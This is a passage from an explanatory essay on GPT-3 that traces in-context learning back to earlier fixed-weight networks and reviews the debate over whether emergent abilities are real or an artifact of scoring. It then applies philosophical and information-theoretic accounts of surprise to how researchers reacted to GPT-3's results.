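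Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, did not acquire in-context learning from the same data, even with the same number of parameters. Chan and colleagues conclude that the architecture and the data are both essential. However, Olsson and colleagues mention an experiment by other researchers in which recurrent networks did better than transformers on artificial text, so the advantage of transformers may depend on the kind of data.

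These models were very small and worked with images, so the experiments cannot establish which features of web text mattered for GPT-3. They do suggest that training on web text may have encouraged in-context learning, even though OpenAI did not train GPT-3 for it. In a few cases, Chan and colleagues also saw in-context learning develop and then fade with further training, as the model came to rely on its parameters instead. This suggests that in-context learning is one of several ways to lower the loss, and that training does not always preserve it.

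### Networks that learned with fixed weights before 2020

Researchers had built networks that learn from their inputs long before language models could, but they deliberately trained those networks to do it.

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells for retaining information over many steps. Each training sequence consisted of examples from a different mathematical function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the new answer. Because the function changed from sequence to sequence, the network could not do well by storing a single function and had to work out the current one from the examples.

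In the hardest test, the functions were quadratic in two variables, with six coefficients chosen at random. After training, the network, which had only 5,373 parameters, could approximate any function of this type from 35 examples without changing them. This was quick but not optimal, since six exact values are generally enough to determine such a function algebraically. When the function changed, the error jumped and then fell again within a few examples. Other kinds of recurrent network failed at a simpler version of the task with logical functions.

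The idea was older than the 2001 paper by Hochreiter and colleagues. They cite a 1990 paper by Cotter and Conwell, *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, and say that earlier work had proved and demonstrated that recurrent networks can carry out a learning procedure internally. They also mention researchers who had used genetic algorithms, which improve programs by simulated evolution, to find such procedures. One was the philosopher David Chalmers, who thirty years later saw hints of general intelligence in GPT-3. The 2001 paper's contribution was to use gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which could handle many more parameters.

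By 2016 several groups were training networks to learn from a few examples in their input. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this work and note that their approach resembles that of Hochreiter and colleagues, since both have an outer loop that changes the parameters and an inner loop that works only through activations.

GPT-2 did something of this kind without training designed for it. Besides prompting it with French and English sentence pairs, Radford and colleagues could get it to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end. This worked because people online often write that abbreviation before a summary.

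### What was new in 2020

The basic behaviour, learning from inputs while parameters stay fixed, was about thirty years old when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-2 had shown a year earlier that it could arise without training aimed at it. In their paper's list of contributions, Brown and colleagues credit Alec Radford with originally demonstrating few-shot learning in language models, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant model would continue to improve.

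GPT-3's results were new in their strength and breadth. The network of 2001 was trained on one family of functions at a time, and GPT-2's results covered few tasks and were mostly weak. GPT-3 used one set of parameters for more than two dozen datasets, and for tasks that Brown and colleagues had invented to be unlike anything in its training text. On TriviaQA it matched systems fine-tuned for such questions. Nobody had previously shown this combination of strength and breadth in a model that wasn't trained for it.

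This is arguably a difference in kind. Olsson and colleagues describe using one model for many tasks without fine-tuning as a notable change to the economics of training models. A user with ten examples can now do what once required fine-tuning. An ability that replaces an established procedure has very different consequences from one that is too weak to use, even if the same mechanism underlies both.

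But we can't judge from an ability's consequences whether it embodies a new idea. Most of the evidence suggests that GPT-3's in-context learning differed from that of earlier models in degree. Accuracy on most tests rose fairly smoothly with size, two-layer models have induction heads, and GPT-2 could already follow examples a little. However, smaller models showed no ability on a few tests, such as the hard inference test, and only the largest model gained much from examples on the analogies. Accuracy on the symbol test also climbed more steeply towards the largest model, and GPT-3's arithmetic was far better than that of the next largest. If GPT-3 had an ability that was new in kind, these tests are better places to look for it than in-context learning as a whole.

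The more fundamental finding seems to be that a model trained only to predict text can learn to follow examples in its prompt. This finding dates more from 2019 than from 2020, although GPT-3 made it much harder to dismiss. Work on induction heads and training data later helped explain it.

### Learning a task or recognising one

The importance of the finding depends partly on whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or only recognises one it learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues described a range of possibilities. At one end, the examples are just like text from the training data. Further along, the task is familiar but the format is new, or the model adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the other end, it learns a skill entirely from scratch. They thought GPT-3's place on this range probably varied from task to task. It must have learned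 to translate during pretraining, because a few sentence pairs don't contain enough information to learn a language from.

The symbol test was the researchers' best evidence for learning. GPT-3 could rarely do it without examples, and the researchers thought such an artificial task was unlikely to appear in the training text, though they weren't certain. A sceptic can reply that GPT-3 had already learned the words, which were among the 10,000 most common in English, and had probably been trained on plenty of text with stray characters in it. The examples might only have shown which of several familiar operations the user wanted.

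GPT-3's accuracy continued to rise between one example and a hundred, but we cannot tell from such scores whether it was learning a task or slowly recognising one it already knew. The rise would seem to count against the sceptic, since one or two examples should be enough to identify a familiar task. On the passage test, however, GPT-3 apparently needed several examples just to recognise the format.

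Experiments in which researchers control the training data are more informative. When Chan and colleagues showed their model an unfamiliar character with a randomly assigned label, its parameters could not have contained the answer. The quadratic functions that Hochreiter and colleagues used were also new to their network. In both cases the network learned new content from its input, but the kind of task was one it had been trained on throughout. Induction heads also fit this description, because the rule for continuing a pattern comes from pretraining and the pattern comes from the prompt.

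So a network can learn new content with an old procedure, and the two answers are less opposed than they first appear. The important question is then how general the procedures are. This is clear for the 2001 network, which could learn quadratic functions and was trained on nothing else. It is hard to tell for GPT-3, because its training text is so large and varied that nobody can list the procedures GPT-3 might have learned from it.

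Later theories differ on whether in-context learning is closer to recognition or to learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites work that explains it as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the network uses the examples to decide which of the possibilities it knows from training is most likely. This is close to recognition. It also cites a paper arguing that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, in effect fitting a function to the examples as they process them, which is closer to learning. Another cited paper links non-Bayesian in-context learning to the diversity of tasks in pretraining, which suggests that the variety of the training data may affect which of the two a network does. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) belongs to a separate line of work on the idea that the network condenses the examples into an internal representation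 of the task.

These descriptions may be compatible, since they concern different aspects of the process and often different models. Induction heads remain a standard part of the explanation. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for graduate students, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) present them as the prototypical circuit. They also note that learning while a model is in use plays a growing role alongside learning in training.

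If GPT-3 mainly recognised tasks from training, the 2020 results showed how many tasks ordinary text contains and how easily a prompt can get the model to perform them. Brown and colleagues thought that even this would be an advance. If GPT-3 also learned new tasks from the prompt, then training it to predict text had produced the sort of learner that Hochreiter and colleagues had to train on purpose. That would be the more important finding, but the evidence for it is stronger in small networks with known training data than in GPT-3.

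## Smooth training loss and sudden skills: the dispute over emergent abilities

GPT-3's arithmetic is the best-known example of a skill that seemed to appear all at once. Ganguli and colleagues report that models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters correctly added two three-digit numbers less than 1 per cent of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters managed 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion managed 80 per cent. Over the same range of sizes, the loss stayed close to the smooth curve that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted in advance.

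Ganguli and colleagues add two more cases. The first is Gopher, a family of language models from the laboratory DeepMind, tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects on which guessing yields 25 per cent. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60. The second is a set of Google models that write computer programs. Going from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of programs that solved the problem from 6 to 13 per cent, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude of model size. This jump is less impressive, since most of the largest model's programs still failed.

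### Why the average loss does not show it

Any single task accounts for a tiny share of the tokens a language model predicts. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of ordinary text belongs to the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 10 to 95 per cent, its loss on them falls from 2.3 to 0.05. Its average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.00002, whereas doubling the parameters lowers it by roughly 0.1. A model family could therefore acquire arithmetic suddenly without a visible change in the scaling curve.

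So a skill can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly, but showing that it did is harder. OpenAI's series had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell how abruptly accuracy on addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent within that 13-fold range. Kamerlingh Onnes's team could locate the jump in mercury's resistance to within a hundredth of a degree. To do the same for addition, a laboratory would have to pay for several more very large training runs.

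### A definition with unpredictability built in

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, a definition that most later work uses or disputes. Scores for such an ability stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

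Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This follows from the definition alone. If all the smaller models score at chance, extrapolating their scores gives chance at every size. Researchers who call an ability emergent in this sense have not separately discovered that it was unpredictable. The definition also rules out only one way of predicting, extending the curve of the same score. Someone with a good theory of what the ability requires, or with a different measurement, might have expected it.

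Some of GPT-3's most striking results are not emergent by this definition. Wei and colleagues mention its record score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where performance rose smoothly and predictably with model size. In their view, the result still changed how researchers saw language models, because a general-purpose model had beaten systems built for the task.

The table shows some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues list as emergent.

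| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Mathematical word problems, with a prompt that elicits intermediate steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
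| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed at judging word meanings partly because it reads text in only one direction, so they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM kept the one-directional design and still performed above chance on the task once Google scaled it up to 540 billion parameters. A larger model of the same general kind was enough, though informed people had thought a change of method might be necessary.

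The sizes in the table depend on the models as well as on the abilities. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model scored near chance, but a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters did better. Wei and colleagues think better training text and differences in design may explain this. One team found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter transformer of a different type.

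### The objection that the score makes the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve gradually and that the jump comes from how researchers score them.

Many tests use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. The table compares this with the average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p).

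| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1% | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As p rises, the number of wrong tokens falls linearly, but exact-match accuracy stays low and then climbs steeply. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 7 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 44. The accuracies at p = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95 are 1, 8 and 77 per cent, which happen to be close to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. The sum of two three-digit numbers has only three or four digits, so GPT-3's chances of getting each token right were probably different. Still, steady improvement on single tokens is enough to produce scores like these.

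Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with a scaling law. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the accuracy on an answer of L tokens is

accuracy(N) = exp(−L × (c / N)^a)

where c and a are positive constants. They admit that a model's errors on different tokens are not really independent, so the formula is only an approximation.

They tested it on four publicly available GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact-match scoring, they showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the scores improved smoothly with model size.

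They also gave the models more questions. If a small model gets each of five tokens right one time in ten, it gets the whole answer right once in 100,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of a few thousand questions. With enough questions, all four models scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. The small models' apparent lack of ability was therefore partly due to the test having too few questions.

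The researchers could not query most other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. They used an existing emergence score, which divides the total change in performance across a model family by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. Five models that score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent give a result of 4, while five that score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80 per cent give 80. Signs of emergence appeared under at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods in BIG-Bench. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grading gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and no marks otherwise.

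Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA on the tasks where it had shown jumps under multiple-choice grading. They used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all the options are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks. Larger networks reconstructed pictures with gradually smaller errors, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off.

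They also worry that researchers can look for a jump in so many places that a few might show one by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and results from about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives a million, which seems to be a slip).

These experiments are strong evidence about GPT-3's arithmetic and more indirect evidence about the other models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some of the published examples appear to be mirages, but they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

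### Whether the jump survives a smoother score

Users often need an answer that is exactly right. A bookkeeper who needs 4,812 has no use for 4,813, and a score that counts correct digits would rate 9,812 just as highly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about practical and policy decisions, where the score that matters may have no smooth version. Schaeffer and colleagues partly agree, writing that the best score arguably depends on what people want. But the need for exact answers doesn't settle whether the model itself changes abruptly.

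In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the right answer, as well as the usual scores, for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench. The loss improved with size even among small models whose usual scores stayed near chance. This supports the Stanford explanation, which Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated. But they said the loss did not help them predict the size at which the usual scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

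The best evidence for a real threshold comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared test scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on at least 2.5 trillion tokens each and tested snapshots along the way.

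On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, so performance depended on how well a model predicted text, whether that came from more parameters or more training.

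Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exams with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option. This probability still stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The multiple-choice format probably doesn't cause the threshold, because the models improved steadily on a reading test with the same kind of options. The researchers suspect that the four tests with a threshold are harder.

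LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that the score can improve without any gain in ability. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and gives 70 per cent to one option at random and 10 per cent to each of the others. Its Brier score, where lower is better, averages about 1.02. If it learns to give every option 25 per cent, the score improves to 0.75, although it is still guessing. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore reflect only better calibration. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA but not the evidence from arithmetic, where Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens.

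Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually once they had left the level of guessing, which is better described as a bend than a leap. They scored the mathematics problems by exact match and did not try a continuous measure, so the Stanford explanation may still apply there. The number 2.2 is also specific to their text and how they divided it into tokens, so one cannot place GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same graph.

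Nobody has a full explanation of why such thresholds exist. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many successive steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that networks learn language in discrete pieces. If so, a network could not do a task that needs five pieces until it had learned all of them. The jump in performance would then be real, even though it would resemble the apparent jump that exact-match scoring produces on a five-token answer.

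### Forecasting an ability from smaller models

If researchers know the loss threshold, they can use a scaling law to estimate how large a model has to be to reach it. With Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to about 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 to about 5 billion, so an error of 0.1 in the threshold can nearly double the estimate. A more basic problem is that Du and colleagues found the threshold using models that had already crossed it.

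Snell and colleagues tried to find it in advance, using only models that still scored near chance. They describe a model's score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is how fast the score rises and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. They noticed that fine-tuning on examples of the task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They fitted the relation

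E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. To estimate when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

They tried this on MMLU, school mathematics, common-sense questions and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the formula to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. When they left out the later snapshots, they could still predict the rise on MMLU and mathematics from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. For the other two tasks, they needed about half.

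This shows that a method other than extending the curve can predict some emergent abilities, which Wei and colleagues' definition allows. But the larger models already existed, and the researchers compared several formulas by how closely each matched the known results, so the agreement probably overstates how well the method would do on a new task. The predictions also extended only to models trained with four times as much computation. GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much computation as GPT-2, so a team with only GPT-2 could not have predicted GPT-3's abilities this way.

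Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. APPS is a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, got almost nothing right. After fine-tuning these models on varying numbers of examples, the researchers estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The corresponding loss is only 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so even a tolerance of 0.1 nats can cover a large difference in size.

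### Variation between training runs

A forecast of this kind assumes that an ability appears at about the same point whenever someone trains a comparable model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this, citing an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could affect a trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights again. Havlík compares neural networks to the weather and other chaotic systems, and thinks it is practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire an ability.

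The point of emergence may vary little even if the details are sensitive. In Du and colleagues' experiment, three separately trained models of different sizes began to do better than guessing at about the same loss. This is evidence that the point is stable, but it comes from only three runs, because their smaller models had too little training to reach the threshold.

The training text does seem to affect the loss at which a skill appears. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text, and measured both versions' loss on the same separate text. The second version began to answer MMLU questions at a higher loss than the first, and the method correctly predicted this order from the small models. Measuring how much chance alone contributes would require training the same large model many times from different starting weights, which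 would be very expensive.

### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

The complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that emergence requires a system to reorganise so that a new, shorter description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its mass and pressure without tracking every molecule. Such a description need not become valid abruptly, and they argue that neither a jump nor surprise makes a property emergent.

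They complain that AI researchers have lost this idea. They say most of the roughly 100 papers covered in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti and others, equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously. They also ask what "cannot be predicted" means, and mention an argument that the so-called emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which improves predictably, combined with fine-tuning on instructions.

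Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence from inside a language model, as well as good scores, to show emergence. Induction heads may be a modest example, because "find the earlier match and copy what followed" is a short description of what many parameters do together. GPT-3's 80 per cent on addition is not enough on its own. A calculator does better, and nobody calls its arithmetic emergent, since engineers designed it. Language models are only partly designed, because people train them towards a goal but do not design the mechanisms that training produces.

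In his review *Emergence* (2025, revised July 2026), the physicist McKenzie also separates emergence from unpredictability. He defines an emergent property as one that a system has but its parts lack, such as the shininess of gold, which a single gold atom does not have. People also associate emergence with features such as discontinuity, which he classes as objective, and unpredictability, which he classes as subjective. He writes that nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient for emergence. By contrast, artificial life researchers had earlier made an observer's surprise part of a test for emergence.

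Havlík, a philosopher, agrees that the argument over scores and loss thresholds misses the point, but he concludes that the abilities of language models are emergent, because they arise from the cooperation of many simple units. Krakauer and colleagues are more reluctant to call them emergent, so people who agree that emergence doesn't require a sudden jump can still disagree about whether language models show it.

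Whether a skill appears without warning matters under any definition of emergence. Ganguli and colleagues worry that a harmful ability could be absent from every model a company has tested and present in the next one. It would make little difference to that company whether the ability was emergent in the physicist's sense.

### The jump and the surprise

McKenzie's distinction between objective and subjective features is useful for understanding GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump in performance is an objective feature of a graph, and Schaeffer and colleagues removed it by changing how the answers were scored. Surprise is subjective because it depends on what people expected before they saw the result.

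Their formula shows how someone might have expected GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition. Suppose a researcher in early 2020 had known that accuracy was 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters and 8 per cent at 13 billion. Fitting the formula to these two points gives about 72 per cent at 175 billion, whatever the number of tokens in the answer, which is close to the actual 80 per cent. But the researcher might just as reasonably have plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size and extended a straight line, which gives about 32 per cent. A more cautious researcher might have doubted that two such low scores meant anything.

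Almost any rising series of scores will look smooth on some scale, so a smooth curve drawn afterwards is weak evidence that the result was foreseeable. The Stanford argument is stronger than that because it uses token edit distance, a natural measure that nobody invented to fit GPT-3. It suggests that people could have been less surprised if they had measured the right thing in smaller models and trusted the trend. It does not show that anyone had done so by 2020, and people who expected GPT-3 to fail at addition were still wrong about how often it would give the right answer.

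Only a forecast made beforehand could have removed the surprise as well as the jump. Snell and colleagues' estimate for APPS is such a forecast, because they named a model size before anyone had trained the model. Testing it would require training a model of about 325 billion parameters on the same text as LLaMA 2.

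## What surprise is, and who was surprised by GPT-3

To say that a result surprised someone usually means that they had thought it unlikely. Information theory measures this with a quantity called surprisal, which *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* defines as

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that someone gave the result beforehand. The unit is the bit. A result that someone was certain of carries zero bits, and every halving of the probability adds one. Suppose two researchers in early 2020 considered whether GPT-3 would get most three-digit sums right. One gave it a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/64. When the paper appeared, the same result carried 1 bit of surprisal for the first researcher and 6 bits for the second.

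The loss by which engineers judge pretraining is an average surprisal, except that they use natural logarithms, so that 1 bit becomes 0.69.

Surprisal therefore depends on the person and the time as well as the result. Neither researcher would be surprised to read the paper again. Surprisal also depends on how one describes the result. The researcher who gave a probability of 1/64 to good arithmetic might have given 9/10 to the statement that GPT-3 would use examples better than GPT-2. For them, the surprisal would then be 6 bits under the first description and 0.15 bits under the second.

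A whole field's surprise is harder to measure. If half of the informed people gave a result a probability of 1/2 and the other half gave it 1/64, their average surprisal is 3.5 bits. If we average their probabilities first, we get about 1/4, or about 2 bits. Both figures are legitimate, and both depend on whom we count as informed.

### Improbable results that surprise nobody

*Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation* (Baras, 2019) describes two ordinary-looking dice, each rolled ten times. The first lands 1642346124 and the second 5555555555. A fair die has the same chance of producing either sequence, about one in 60 million (26 bits of surprisal). Only the second sequence would make most people suspicious, so low probability alone does not make an outcome surprising.

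Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, propose a measure that treats the two sequences differently. They start with the probabilities that an observer gives to various hypotheses about the world. When new data arrive, the observer updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence. Surprise is the distance between the beliefs before and after:

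surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

Here M is a hypothesis, D is the data, P(M) and P(M|D) are the probabilities of M before and after seeing the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Itti and Baldi call the unit of surprise a "wow". If the data don't change the probability of any hypothesis, the surprise is zero, however improbable the data were.

For example, suppose an observer thinks a coin has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being two-headed and is otherwise fair. Someone tosses it twenty times.

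| Result of twenty tosses | Surprisal | Chance of a two-headed coin afterwards | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular mixed sequence | 20 bits | 0 | 0.001 wows |
| Heads every time | 10 bits | 99.9% | 9.9 wows |

For this observer, the mixed sequence is about a thousand times less probable than twenty heads, because a two-headed coin could not have produced it. But it barely changes what the observer believes, since they were already nearly certain the coin was fair. Twenty heads would change their mind and convince them that the coin is two-headed.

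Itti and Baldi developed the measure to study vision. Randomly coloured pixels on a screen change constantly, but they soon stop being surprising because the viewer has nothing more to learn from them. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72 per cent of the shifts in gaze went towards places that were more surprising than average. This is some evidence that people respond to what the measure captures, though Itti and Baldi computed it without considering what the viewers believed about the scenes.

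*Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (2017), by the philosopher Martin Smith, discusses the opening of a Tom Stoppard play in which coins land heads 92 times in a row. The character Guildenstern remarks that each coin was as likely to land heads as tails, so none of the throws should surprise anyone. Smith argues that Guildenstern is right. An observer who was completely certain that the coins were fair would have no belief to revise, but few people are so sure. Someone who thought there was one chance in a trillion of a trick that always produces heads would be almost certain of the trick after 92 throws.

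### Horwich's account

The philosopher Paul Horwich gave a similar account in 1982. As Baras quotes him, an improbable event is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the circumstances that made it seem improbable. For the die that lands on five ten times, the assumed circumstance is that the die is fair. Horwich also requires an initially implausible alternative that would make the event highly probable, such as a die weighted towards five.

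Baras points out that these are two different conditions. Horwich told him that the first is his official account and the second is only one way of meeting it. Baras gives two numerical examples in which one condition holds without the other. In the first, an event lowers someone's confidence in C from 90 to 50 per cent, although the event had a probability of only 0.5 per cent even if C was false. In the second, K would make the event 90 per cent likely, but K was so improbable beforehand that confidence in C falls only from 99.9 to 91 per cent.

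Both situations could arise with GPT-3. A sceptic might give up the belief that language models would soon stop improving without having any theory on which GPT-3 should get 80 per cent of three-digit sums right. Another might agree that the scaling hypothesis explains the results well and still think it very unlikely. (The scaling hypothesis is the view that enlarging simple neural networks is enough to produce general intelligence.)

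Surprisal and change in belief can even rank people in opposite orders. The reader of nostalgebraist's post whose confidence in scaling rose from perhaps 60 per cent to 90 changed it by the right amount, assuming the results were six times as likely if scaling works as if it does not. The table compares this reader with two imaginary, more sceptical ones, using assumed probabilities for the results of 0.6 if scaling works and 0.1 if it does not.

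| Confidence in scaling before | Surprisal of the results | Confidence afterwards | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 bits | 90% | 0.33 wows |
| 10% | 2.7 bits | 40% | 0.45 wows |
| 1% | 3.3 bits | 6% | 0.08 wows |

The firmest sceptic found the results the most improbable but changed their mind the least. They might prefer another explanation, for example that test questions left in the training text had inflated the scores, though Brown and colleagues concluded that these questions had little effect on most tests.

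Philosophers have also objected that surprise involves more than probabilities. Harker, in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), accepts that a surprising event must be improbable but argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising*, interpret Harker as saying that a surprise is contrary to what someone expected. They themselves argue that a fact merits surprise only if it is both unexpected and significant to the person. For example, no reader expects an abstract to have exactly 190 words, but nobody is surprised to read one that does.

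They also distinguish what surprises people from what ought to surprise them. Suppose you come home on your birthday and see your friends' bicycles parked outside. If you miss the clue, the party will surprise you, but the surprise is unfitting because you should have expected it. Similarly, one can ask whether the research published by early 2020 should have led people to expect GPT-3's abilities.

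### Three sources of surprise

Itti and Baldi say that surprise requires uncertainty, which may come from randomness, missing information or limited computing resources. GPT-3 probably surprised people because they lacked information, held a wrong theory, or had not worked out the consequences of what they knew, rather than because of randomness.

The simplest kind of surprise comes from missing information. Before Brown and colleagues published their paper, people outside OpenAI could not know how well the smaller models in the series did at arithmetic. Those scores would have given them some reason to expect a much better score from GPT-3.

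Someone can also have plenty of information and interpret it with a wrong theory. Kamerlingh Onnes had years of measurements when the jump in mercury's resistance contradicted his model. A wrong theory is harder to correct than missing information because people tend to interpret new measurements with it too.

People may also know the relevant facts and principles without seeing what follows from them. Turing (1950) described this case in a paper on whether machines can think. He was answering an objection from Ada Lovelace's 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. Lovelace wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise.

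Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this was largely because he did not calculate enough to decide what to expect, or calculated hastily and carelessly. He might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, then forget the assumption by the time he did the experiment and be surprised by the result. In this example, his surprise came partly from a wrong belief, which suggests that surprise often has more than one source.

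Turing thought that people deny machines can surprise us because they assume that when a mind learns a fact, all the consequences of that fact occur to it at once. He wrote that this assumption is often useful but false, and that it leads people to see no merit in merely working out consequences from data and general principles.

Turing did not expect to silence his critic, who he thought would answer that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. Turing replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when it comes from a person or a book. This leaves open whether the surprise is evidence of anything about the machine.

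In a sense, OpenAI determined GPT-3's abilities when it chose the network, the training text, the parameters' starting values and the rule for adjusting them. The finished model followed from these choices, apart from the effects of small irregularities in the hardware. Nobody, however careful, could have calculated the result on paper. The only known way to find it was to train the model, so in Turing's terms the training was OpenAI's calculation.

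Readers could have reached other consequences by ordinary reasoning. Someone who thought through Radford and colleagues' remarks about demonstrations of tasks on web pages could have expected a larger model to be better at following examples, but could not have said how much better. So a person whom GPT-3 surprised might have overlooked something they could have worked out, or might have lacked the result of a calculation that only a well-funded laboratory could do, and they may not know which.

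### What OpenAI's researchers expected

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, which they called "plausible". They knew that language models had grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters in the preceding years and that each increase had improved the results. But GPT-2 had scored only 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, more than 35 points below the best system of 2020. They said that in-context learning needed substantial improvement to become practical. GPT-3 later scored 85 on the same test with examples in its prompt.

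If "plausible" means a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, the result carried between 0.3 and 1.7 bits for OpenAI's researchers, which is at most a mild surprise. The essayist Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. OpenAI would probably not have spent this on something it thought hopeless, but a company may reasonably pay for a long shot if success would be valuable enough.

They also wrote the sentence after seeing the results. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier forecast only the loss, and the GPT-3 paper contains no earlier estimate of how well the model would add, translate or answer questions. So we can say that OpenAI expected improvement, but not how much.

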